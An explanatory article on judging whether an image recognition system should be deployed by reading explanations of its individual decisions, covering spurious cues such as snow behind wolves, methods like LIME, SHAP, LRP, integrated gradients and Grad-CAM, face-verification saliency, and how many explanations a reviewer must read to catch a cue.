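# Using Explanations of Individual Decisions to Judge Whether a Recognition System Should Be Deployed

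## The deployment decision and why test accuracy is not enough

A recognition system is a trained model that assigns a label or an identity to an input, most often an image. Researchers have built such systems to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and biologists use them to identify animals in photographs from unattended cameras. Developers collect examples with known labels, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those labels, so no one writes the rule that leads from image to label. The developers then test the model on held-out data, which are examples they kept out of training, and count how often it is right.

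The deployer has to decide from the test accuracy whether to use the system as it stands, restrict it to certain conditions, send it back for repair, or withhold it. Test accuracy is good evidence only to the extent that the held-out data resemble what the system will encounter in use. A model can score well by relying on a background or watermark that happens to appear with the right label in the collected images, but it will fail where that association no longer holds. Explanations of individual decisions are worth reading because they can reveal such a cue before deployment.

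### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and an explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows of medicine. This helps her with that patient, but it does not settle whether the hospital should run the model on every patient who comes in next year.

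A deployer needs to trust the model as a whole, and that trust does not follow simply from trust in its individual predictions. An unsound model can make thousands of predictions that are correct when checked against the photographs, and even a sound model makes some mistakes.

### What makes a cue spurious

A spurious cue is an input feature that predicts the label in the collected data but is not reliably connected to it when the system is in use. Other names for this problem include shortcut, spurious correlation, confounder and Clever Hans behaviour. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to the questioner's small involuntary movements. It answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35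 when it could not.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that shortcut learning has no agreed formal definition, and proposes one. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a fairly clean definition that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. In the training data, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but in deployment it does not. Formally, the spurious part and the label are dependent given the core part under the training distribution, and independent given the core part under the deployment distribution.

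*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) instead defines spurious correlations relative to the task. Someone decides which features are relevant to solving the task as intended, and any correlation between the label and another feature is spurious. Some of these correlations are world-induced, such as the one between waterbirds and water, because waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do. Others are sampling-induced and exist only because of how someone collected the images, such as when every waterbird photograph in the collection has a photographer's signature.

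The difference between these definitions matters to a deployer. Suppose that wolves live in snow more often than huskies do, and that the system will operate in the same country where the developers took their pictures. On a blurred photograph, snow then provides information beyond what the visible part of the animal shows, both in training and in use, so the probabilistic definition does not count it as spurious. The task-based definition does, provided the task is to judge the animal by its body. The task-based answer seems safer for a deployment review, since the connection between wolves and snow ends when the snow melts. But it requires somebody to specify the task. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, for example, the background would be relevant and the beak would be spurious.

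### How a held-out score can mislead

In an invented collection of 1,000 photographs, 475 of the 500 wolves stand in snow, but only 25 of the 500 huskies do. A model that has learned only "snow means wolf" correctly classifies the 475 wolves in snow and the 475 huskies on bare ground, so it gets 950 out of 1,000 right, or 95%, without using any feature of the animal. If the deployer then moves the model to a place where half of each species stand in snow, its accuracy falls to 50%.

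| Photographs | In the collection | In the new place | Result of "snow means wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 475 | 250 | right |
| Wolf on bare ground | 25 | 250 | wrong |
| Husky in snow | 25 | 250 | wrong |
| Husky on bare ground | 475 | 250 | right |
| Accuracy | 95% | 50% | |

The model is the same in both columns. With equal numbers of both animals, the accuracy of the rule is (a + 1 − b) / 2, where a is the share of wolves in snow and b is the share of huskies in snow. Its accuracy therefore depends only on how often each animal appears in snow, not on what the animals look like. In a place where 5% of wolves and 95% of huskies stood in snow, the same model would be right 5% of the time.

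Testing on held-out data did not help the developers, because the held-out photographs came from the same collection as the training set, and wolves appear in snow about as often in both. If the developers set aside 200 of the 1,000 photographs at random, they should expect snow in about 95 of 100 wolf photographs and about 5 of 100 husky photographs, so the snow rule scores 95% again. More data of the same kind does not help either. The usual 95% margin of error around that score is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 held-out photographs and about 0.4 with 10,000, but the score still measures accuracy on this collection rather than accuracy in deployment.

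Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, state the condition mathematically. They define the risk as R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))], where X is an input, Y its true label, f(X) the model's output, L the loss (here 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one), and E the average over the inputs the model will meet in deployment. Those inputs aren't available in advance, so developers average L over held-out examples instead. The result is informative only if those examples are reasonably like draws from deployment. If the model will be used on new patients, hospitals or cameras, the held-out set must contain new ones too. In their example, 600 short stretches of brain recording from 30 people count as only 30 independent cases for a claim about new people. Repeating a random split of the recordings many times makes the estimate more stable, but it still doesn't test the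 model on new people.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of the problem. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve that task: the shape of the object, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and the location. All three pass a test on similar images, and nothing in the training data identifies shape as the intended rule. The network had learned location, and its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the objects.

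Training may even favour the unintended rule. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, this is more likely when the spurious cue is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a two-layer network trained on a simple logical task, the spurious feature inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is at its maximum. This task is far simpler than recognising a wolf in a photograph, but the result suggests that careless engineering is not the only cause of the problem.

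### The same gap in real data

Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, found a shortcut much like the snow rule in a widely used set of children's chest X-rays. They trained a classifier only on properties of the image files, such as dimensions, file size and compression settings, with no pixels and so no anatomy. Inside the training pool, it predicted pneumonia with a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on sick and healthy children) of 0.992. On the official test images it scored 0.496, which is chance level. The experiment proves that a developer who pooled all the images and split them at random could report a near-perfect score for a model that uses no information about lungs, but it does not prove that any image model trained on this pool uses such traces.

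In practice, image models usually rely on both the intended feature and the spurious one. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted cut-out birds onto new backgrounds so that 95% of the waterbirds in training were over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, the same proportions as for the wolves and huskies above. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% accuracy on average, weighted by the training proportions, and 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Two other ordinary networks, which differed only in training settings, averaged 95.7% and 93.8%, with worst-group accuracies of 21.3% and 6.7%. Across the three networks, average accuracy varied by only 3.5 points, while worst-group accuracy, the measure that matters when the backgrounds change, varied by more than 50.

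The model with the higher test accuracy can also be the wrong one to deploy. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate newsgroup posts on atheism from posts on Christianity, and it classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly. An explanation showed that it relied on words such as "Posting". That word is part of the message header and appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. A second version, trained without many such features, scored 88.6% on held-out posts. But on web pages about the same two subjects, the second version scored 69.0% and the original 57.3%.

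Systems that recognize wild animals in photographs are ordinarily used in places where they were not trained. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a system on pictures from ten fixed cameras in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken on other days by the same cameras and on pictures from nine new locations. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar cameras and 41.04% at the new ones. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, both error rates fell by more than half, to 8.14% and 19.56%, but a gap remained, so background probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

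Newer systems do better. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a camera-trap model with an accuracy of 0.901 on outside datasets, and between 0.894 and 0.913 in each of desert, savanna and woodland. The similar accuracy across habitats suggests that the model does not depend on the background of any one of them, but accuracy figures cannot rule out that it relies on a cue common to all three. Larger models still have the general problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) catalogues 124 spurious correlations that mislead large models trained on images and text together, including one that leads a model to describe a person as wet because there is a lake nearby.

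### What explanations add

A deployer should obtain test data from the place of use if possible. Such data may not exist yet, though, and even when they do, a drop in accuracy shows that there is a fault but not what it is. Vangala and colleagues showed that their official test images differed from the training pool, most of all for healthy children, but they could not find out why from the released records. A test built to expose a model's reliance on one cue also reveals little about its reliance on others. Varying the size of the stars and moons would expose a model that counts white pixels but not one that uses location.

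A local explanation describes what drove one decision of a model. For images, it is commonly an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, which scores each pixel or region by its contribution to the decision. If the map for a correctly labelled wolf is bright on the snow and dark on the wolf, the reader has reason to suspect that the model relies on snow, even before it makes a mistake. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a classifier that detected snow to see whether people would notice.

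An attribution map can score only what is in the image, so it cannot show that a missing feature caused an error. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch added to the training images. When the model misclassified a test image without the patch, an attribution map of that image could not show the patch. Similarly, when a model that relies on snow to identify wolves calls a wolf on bare ground a husky, the map cannot show the missing snow.

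One map explains one decision, but the deployer wants to know how the model decides across all the inputs it is meant for. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) describes building up to this by understanding single instances, then groups of similar instances, then larger parts of the model, and then the whole. This is not guaranteed to work because, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, a feature that matters greatly near one input may matter little across the model, and the reverse.

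### The steps of a review

A deployment review built on explanations runs in this order.

1. State which cues are legitimate. For the wolf classifier this might be the muzzle, ears, coat and build, and not the ground. Writing it down first keeps anyone from fitting the standard to the maps afterwards.
2. Explain decisions, by producing a local explanation for each of a large number of inputs.
3. Select some to read, since no one has time for all of them. The explanations can guide the choice, so that the reader does not see the same cue twenty times and miss a rarer one.
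4. Judge them. A reviewer, meaning a person who reads explanations in order to judge a model, compares each with the list of legitimate cues and notes what looks wrong.
5. Test the suspicions. A bright patch of snow on a map is a hypothesis about the model. An intervention test adds or removes the suspected cue and measures how often the decision changes, which is a direct measure of the model's reliance on it.
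6. Combine the explanations into a global picture, and check how closely that picture reproduces the model's actual outputs (its fidelity) and to what share of decisions it applies (its coverage).
7. Decide whether to deploy, restrict, repair or withhold the system, with the held-out accuracy and the findings of the review side by side.

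## Methods for explaining one decision

Most methods for explaining a single decision produce an attribution map. Some alter the image many times and record how the output changes, while others trace the output back through the calculations inside the model. The map for the same decision can differ between methods and between settings of one method, so a reviewer needs to know what each setting does.

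Several examples below use the same invented photograph, which a classifier labels as a wolf with probability 0.90. The photograph has three regions, which are the animal, the snow and the sky.

### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to explain any classifier's decisions without access to its inner workings. LIME approximates the classifier with a much simpler model that has to be accurate only for close variations of the image being explained.

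1. A segmentation algorithm divides the image x into regions of adjoining, similar pixels, known as superpixels.
2. LIME makes many copies of the image and greys out a random selection of regions in each. For each copy z, a string z′ of ones and zeros records which regions are on (1) and off (0).
3. It runs the model f on every copy and records the output for the class it is explaining.
4. It gives each copy a proximity weight, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
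5. It fits a linear model, g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + …, by choosing the numbers w that minimise the weighted squared loss, Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]².

The explanation consists of the coefficients w₁, w₂ and so on, one for each region. An image may have dozens of regions, so LIME keeps only K of them. It selects these K regions with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

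Three regions give only eight possible copies, so the fit is easy to check by hand. In this table, the proximity weight halves for each region that is greyed out.

| Animal | Snow | Sky | Proximity weight | Wolf probability | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 1 | 0.90 | 0.867 |
| on | on | off | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.867 |
| off | on | on | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.567 |
| on | off | on | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.267 |
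| off | on | off | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.567 |
| on | off | off | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.267 |
| off | off | on | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.033 |
| off | off | off | 0.125 | 0.10 | −0.033 |

The best fit gives the snow a coefficient of 0.60, the animal 0.30 and the sky 0, with w₀ = −0.033. With these proximity weights, each coefficient is a weighted average of the region's effects. Snow adds 0.70 to the probability when the animal is visible and 0.40 when it is not. The copies with the animal visible have twice the total weight of those without it, so the snow's coefficient is (2 × 0.70 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.60. A limit of K = 2 would drop the sky and change nothing else.

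The result depends on σ. If each greyed region cut a copy's weight to a tenth instead of a half, the snow's coefficient would be 0.67 and the animal's 0.37. With equal weights for all copies, they would be 0.55 and 0.25. The segmentation matters more, because if it put the animal and the snow in one region, LIME would report a single large coefficient and the reviewer could not tell which of the two the model relied on. The result also varies by chance whenever LIME samples the copies instead of trying all of them, which Carrillo and colleagues list as a general drawback of methods that use only inputs and outputs.

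LIME explains each class separately. Ribeiro and colleagues ran it on a photograph to which a network assigned probabilities of 0.32 for electric guitar, 0.24 for acoustic guitar and 0.21 for Labrador. The guitar was acoustic, but the explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. The explanation images showed only regions with positive coefficients, which made them easier to read but hid any region that counted against the class.

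Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a limit of LIME that no choice of settings removes. LIME scores regions, and no list of regions can express a property of the whole image. If a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, greying out some regions leaves the sepia tone in all the others. Methods such as TCAV address these properties by looking for concepts inside the model. A second limit is that the linear fit may be poor even close to the original image if the model's behaviour there is strongly non-linear. The software can warn the reviewer of this by reporting how well the fit matches the recorded outputs.

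### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the image regions are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The regions are added to an empty image one at a time, and each region's Shapley value is the change in output when it is added, averaged over all possible orders.

The animal and the snow can be added to the image in two orders. If the snow comes first, it raises the wolf probability from 0.10 to 0.50, and the animal then raises it to 0.90, so each contributes 0.40. If the animal comes first, it contributes 0.10 and the snow 0.70. Averaged over the two orders, the snow contributes 0.55 and the animal 0.25. These add up to 0.80, the difference between the full image (0.90) and the empty one (0.10).

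For M regions, the value of region i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of other regions and |S| is the number of regions in the set. With two regions both factors are 1/2, as in the calculation above.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use Shapley values in a method called SHAP. They consider all explanations that, like LIME's, add up one score per feature, and ask for three properties. The scores plus a constant must equal the model's output (local accuracy). A feature missing from the input must score zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature's contribution to every combination of other features grows or stays the same, its score must not fall (consistency). They prove that only Shapley values have all three properties. In the example above, LIME lacks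 local accuracy, since its fit gives 0.867 for the original photograph and the model gives 0.90.

Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME's regression can yield Shapley values with different proximity weights. Their version, Kernel SHAP, gives a copy with k of M regions visible the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions from M. With four regions, the weight is 1/4 for copies with one or three regions visible and 1/8 for copies with two. A nearly blank image therefore counts as much as a nearly complete one, whereas LIME would give the nearly blank one less weight. This equal weighting comes with requiring the scores to add up. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suspect that such combinations of visible and hidden regions, which may be unlike anything in the training data, lead to artefacts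 in the scores.

The choice of what replaces a hidden region can change which region ranks highest. LIME greys the region out. SHAP, in principle, averages the output over inputs that share the visible features, and a common approximation fills the gaps with values from other examples. Suppose the software replaces hidden snow with the same part of another photograph, drawn from a collection in which half the photographs show snow, but still greys out the animal. The replacement then shows snow half the time. The average output without the original snow rises from 0.20 to 0.55 with the animal visible and from 0.10 to 0.30 without it. The snow's value falls to 0.275, the animal's rises to 0.325, and a reviewer who reads only the ranking would conclude that the model relies mainly on the animal. Both calculations are correct, but greying out the snow measures its effect compared with nothing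 recognisable, while replacing it measures its effect compared with a typical photograph from the collection.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted inputs from the layer below and passes the result on. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts from the network's output and distributes it backwards through the layers to the pixels.

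Neuron i has activation aᵢ, and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ leads from it to neuron j in the next layer, so it contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to j. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, then i receives a share in proportion to that contribution:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ) × Rⱼ,

where h runs over all the neurons that feed j. The relevance of the output neuron is the model's score, f(x). Each neuron passes on exactly as much as it received, so the total stays the same in every layer, and the pixel scores add up to f(x). This is the conservation property.

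For example, suppose two pixels, p and q, feed two neurons, and the output is the sum of their activations. Pixel p contributes 3 to the first neuron and −1 to the second, and q contributes 1 to the first and 3 to the second. The activations are 4 and 2, so the score is 6. Working backwards, the method splits the first neuron's relevance of 4 into 3 for p and 1 for q, and the second neuron's relevance of 2 into −1 for p and 3 for q. Adding each pixel's shares gives p a relevance of 2 and q a relevance of 4.

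Many versions of LRP keep only positive contributions. The second neuron then passes all its relevance to q, and the pixels end up equal, with 3 each. Both results conserve the total of 6. Bach and colleagues state that conservation does not determine a unique answer or guarantee a meaningful one. They construct a rule that conserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count as evidence against the prediction.

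*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) lists several LRP rules for different kinds of layer. One adds a small number ε to the denominator, which keeps the shares from becoming extremely large when contributions nearly cancel. Another divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights alone. The paper uses this rule for networks that play Atari games, because the black background has pixel value 0 and would otherwise receive no relevance. A reviewer who compares LRP maps from two models should therefore check that the same rules produced both.

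Conservation makes the scores meaningful when added over a region, so a reviewer can sum the relevance of all snow pixels and compare it with the total instead of judging brightness by eye. The reviewer needs the raw scores for this, because software often rescales each map to its own maximum before displaying it.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP depends on how a network arranges its calculation, so it can give different maps for two networks that produce identical outputs on every input. This is a serious objection for a deployment review, because two such networks would make the same mistakes in use, and a difference between their maps is no reason to deploy one rather than the other.

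### Integrated gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel changes slightly. It fails as a measure of the pixel's importance when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1.

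Their method, integrated gradients, collects gradients along a path. It starts from a baseline image x′, usually black, and changes it gradually into the actual image x. The score of pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα,

where F is the model's output for the chosen class and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In words, it is the total change in the pixel multiplied by the average gradient along the way. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, as it should be. The pixel scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

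Software replaces the integral with a sum over steps. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the exact value.

Integrated gradients can disagree with Shapley values even when both use the same baseline. For example, they disagree on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first input is smaller all along the straight path from the baseline, so integrated gradients give it the full score of 1 and the second input 0. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because neither can raise the output while the other stays at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

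The baseline has the same role as the value for "absent" in LIME. A pixel that equals the baseline scores zero whatever the model does with it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose pixels score zero when the baseline is black. In the wolf photograph, the white snow differs from a black baseline more than anything else does, so for the same average gradient a snow pixel scores higher than a pixel of dark fur. With a white baseline, pure white snow would score zero.

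Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is near zero, as it usually is for a black image. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) argues that a black image is a statistical outlier for most trained models, and suggests that a baseline suitable for all inputs may not exist. One alternative is random noise. Another, from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), is to average over many baselines taken from the dataset, so that no single colour is unimportant by definition. A reviewer who suspects that the model relies on a white, black or uniformly coloured cue should use at least two baselines.

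### Grad-CAM

Image models often belong to a type called convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. The last such layer produces a set of feature maps, which are coarse grids showing where in the image each learned feature is present. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses these grids in place of pixels. For class c with score y, it first computes an importance for each feature map Aᵏ by averaging the gradient over the Z cells of the grid:

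αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

It then adds the maps together with these importances and sets negative values to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Suppose two feature maps have importances of 0.5 and −0.2 for "wolf". Their values are 4 and 0 in a snow cell, and 1 and 3 in an animal cell. The snow cell gets 2.0. The animal cell gets 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which Grad-CAM displays as 0. The reviewer sees bright snow and a dark animal, and can't tell that the animal counted slightly against "wolf". If the importances for "husky" are −0.5 and 0.2, the husky map of the same photograph has 0 on the snow and 0.1 on the animal. Dividing each map by its own maximum would make that 0.1 as bright as the snow in the wolf map.

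The grid also limits the detail in a Grad-CAM map. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard face network that reduces a 112 × 112 pixel image to a 7 × 7 grid, or one cell for every 16 × 16 pixels. A small watermark next to an animal's ear could fall in the same cell as the ear. Grad-CAM is good at locating a broad background cue but not at separating two things that are close together.

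### Counterfactual images

Carrillo and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to an input that changes the predicted label. For an image x, the method searches for the image closest to x that the model assigns to a different class. If turning the snow to grass changes the label from "wolf" to "husky" while the animal stays the same, the reviewer can understand the explanation without a colour scale.

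A search for the smallest change that alters a prediction would often return an image that looks identical to the original, because pixel changes too small for people to notice can dramatically change the prediction. Methods therefore restrict the search to plausible images, usually with a second model that generates them. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes one such method, MedXGAN, which trains an image generator together with the classifier and uses it to edit the image until the classifier's output is about zero. The edited image can also replace the black baseline in integrated gradients, and the scores then measure the difference between the original image and a realistic one without the predicted class.

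The counterfactual image depends on the target class and the measure of closeness, and at least as much on the generator. If the generator learned from photographs in which wolves nearly always stand in snow, it may change the animal and the ground together, and the reviewer cannot tell which one changed the label. But a counterfactual image can show changes that are not confined to a region. For the "retro" classifier, the counterfactual could be the same photograph in full colour.

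### Ranking influential training examples

Some methods score the training images by their effect on the decision, rather than scoring parts of the image under review. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes several ways to do this. Influence functions estimate how the decision would change if one training example had more weight or were missing. They require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter in the model. For a model with only a million parameters, that matrix would have a trillion entries.

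A cheaper score compares gradients. For each example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters shows how the parameters would have to change to fit that example better. If a training image and the image under review call for similar changes, learning from the first also reduces the loss on the second. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

score = cos(∇L(test), ∇L(train)).

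The score is the cosine similarity between two gradients, so it ranges from −1 to 1. For a model with only two parameters and gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3), it would be 24/25 = 0.96. A positive score marks a helpful training example, and a negative score marks a harmful one, such as an image that the model represents much like the image being explained but that has a different label.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* then applies an attribution method to the score to show which parts of a training image made it influential. In one training image of a person and a dog, the person was the most influential part for a test image of a person, and the dog was the most influential part for a test image of a dog.

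Such a ranking can help explain errors that an attribution map cannot, as when a model that relies on snow to recognize wolves calls a wolf on bare ground a husky. The most harmful training examples are then likely to be huskies on bare ground, and a reviewer who sees ten of them in a row may notice the background they share. The ranking depends on the scoring formula and on the label used in the loss. Reviewers can use the true label to find examples that hurt accuracy, or the predicted label to find those that support the mistake.

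### Access and cost

A deployer who built the model can use any of these methods, but one who bought it may have only an interface that accepts an image and returns an answer.

| Method | Access needed | Work for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | inputs and outputs | one run for each altered copy, often thousands |
| Shapley values, exact | inputs and outputs | 2ᴹ runs for M regions |
| Kernel SHAP | inputs and outputs | one run for each sampled copy |
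| LRP | weights and activations in every layer | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | gradients with respect to pixels | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Grad-CAM | activations and gradients at one layer | one forward pass and part of a backward pass |
| Counterfactual image | outputs, often gradients, and an image generator | a search, after training the generator |
| Ranking by gradient cosine | parameters, training images and labels | one gradient for each training example |

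LIME works even if the interface returns only a label, because the output can be recorded as 1 for the class being explained and 0 for any other. Exact Shapley values are practical for about ten regions, which take 1,024 runs, but not for 50, which would take more than 10¹⁵ runs.

The computing time per explanation limits how many decisions a review can cover. Ribeiro and colleagues reported about 10 minutes for each LIME explanation of a large image network. At that rate, 1,000 photographs would take almost seven days. Hardware is much faster than it was in 2016, but LIME still needs thousands of runs of the network per explanation, while LRP or Grad-CAM needs about one. Ranking training examples by gradients takes a lot of computation for the first decision but less for later ones if the deployer can store the training gradients.

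### When the system compares two faces

A face verification system receives two images and decides whether they show the same person. It converts each image into a list of numbers (512 in the networks that Ozturk and colleagues use), computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, and accepts the pair if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Because the system produces no class score, an explanation method needs another number to explain. The similarity is the simplest choice. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) instead builds a confidence value from the similarity, the threshold and the correct answer, and existing methods can then treat this value like a class score.

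The explanation also has to cover both images and account for rejections. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023) argue in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* that highlighting the important parts of one face is not enough, because which parts matter depends on the other face. On their definition, an explanation should show which regions of each image the model treats as similar if it accepts the pair, and which it treats as dissimilar if it rejects it.

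CorrRISE needs no access to the model's internals. It generates 500 random masks, each with ten square patches of 30 × 30 pixels that dim the image by random amounts. It applies each mask to the first face, leaves the second face intact, and records the similarity. For every pixel, it then computes the correlation across the 500 masks between the mask's value at that pixel and the similarity. A pixel belongs to a similar region if the similarity tends to be higher when the pixel is visible, which gives a positive correlation, and to a dissimilar region if the similarity tends to be lower. The method then repeats the procedure with the faces swapped, for a total of about 1,000 masked runs. It never masks both faces at once, because a system may accept two unrelated faces as a match when the same mask is applied to both.

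In correctly accepted pairs, the similar regions were mostly eyes, noses and mouths, and the dissimilar ones were often backgrounds and hats. When the system wrongly accepted two different people, the maps showed similar noses and mouths and no strongly dissimilar region. A reviewer checking for spurious cues would look for similar regions outside the face, which two passport photographs from the same booth might produce.

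Lu and colleagues compared CorrRISE with versions of LIME and Grad-CAM adapted to explain similarity. They removed the highest-scoring pixels first and measured the area under the curve as accuracy fell, with a lower figure indicating a better map. On a standard set of face photographs, CorrRISE scored 23.29%, LIME 38.48% and Grad-CAM 50.65%. The same team devised both CorrRISE and this version of the measure. The comparison used only matching pairs, so it provides no evidence about the maps that explain rejections.

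Masks are unnecessary when the system's gradients are available. *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (2024) traces the numbers that represent each face back to the pixels, weights the resulting maps by how closely the two faces match on each number, and combines them into separate maps of similarity and dissimilarity. The explanation needs another adjustment for identification, where the system searches a gallery of known faces for the best match to a new one. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) proposes a map for each of the top few gallery images, showing which pixels resemble the new face, so that a reviewer can compare the best match with the runners-up.

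Ozturk and colleagues build a system whose score is already a sum, rather than explaining a system afterwards. Their network processes a face only as small overlapping patches and averages the results, so the similarity of two faces is, up to scaling, the sum of the similarities between all pairs of patches. With patches of 56 × 56 pixels in a 112 × 112 image, it was more accurate than leading conventional systems, and with 28 × 28 patches it was still competitive. Using this method requires the deployer to replace the existing system, and the sum shows which patches mattered but not what within them affected the score.

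Explanations in words can name such properties. *VerLM* (2026) describes pairs of faces in sentences that list features such as face shape, eye colour and eyebrows. But its printed examples describe different pairs in nearly the same terms, each with an oval face, almond-shaped dark brown eyes and fair skin. Features that so many people share cannot explain why a system accepted one particular pair. A reviewer would still have to alter a feature, such as the eyebrows, and see whether the similarity changed.

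## Choosing which decisions to review and how many

A reviewer can read only some of the explanations a computer can produce, so the deployer has to decide how many she should read and which decisions they should come from. Both choices affect whether the review finds a spurious cue, because she can notice a cue only if it appears in an explanation she reads.

### The chance of missing a cue

Suppose a watermark drives a share p of a model's decisions, and the explanation of any such decision shows the watermark. If the deployer picks n decisions at random, the chance that none of their explanations shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

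If a cue drives 5% of a model's decisions, the chance that none of ten explanations shows it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Ten explanations that don't show such a cue are therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use one. To reduce the chance of missing a cue to 5%, a reviewer needs at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) explanations, where p is the share of decisions the cue drives. This gives 59 explanations for a cue that drives 5% of decisions and 299 for one that drives 1%.

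A reviewer may also look at the watermark on a map without noticing it. If she notices it with probability s each time, the chance of missing it in all n explanations becomes (1 − ps)ⁿ. At p = 5%, a reviewer who notices the watermark half the time has to read 119 explanations instead of 59.

| Share of decisions the cue drives | Chance that 10 explanations all miss it | Explanations for a 95% chance of seeing it once | The same, if the reviewer notices it half the time |
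|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 82% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 | 598 |

For small p, the number of explanations needed is close to 3 / (ps). These numbers assume that there is one cue and that the reviewer needs to see it only once. If the model relied on five separate cues, each driving 5% of decisions, a reviewer who read 59 explanations would miss at least one cue about 22% of the time. If she would dismiss a single odd map as noise, she needs 93 explanations for a 95% chance of seeing a cue that drives 5% of decisions at least twice.

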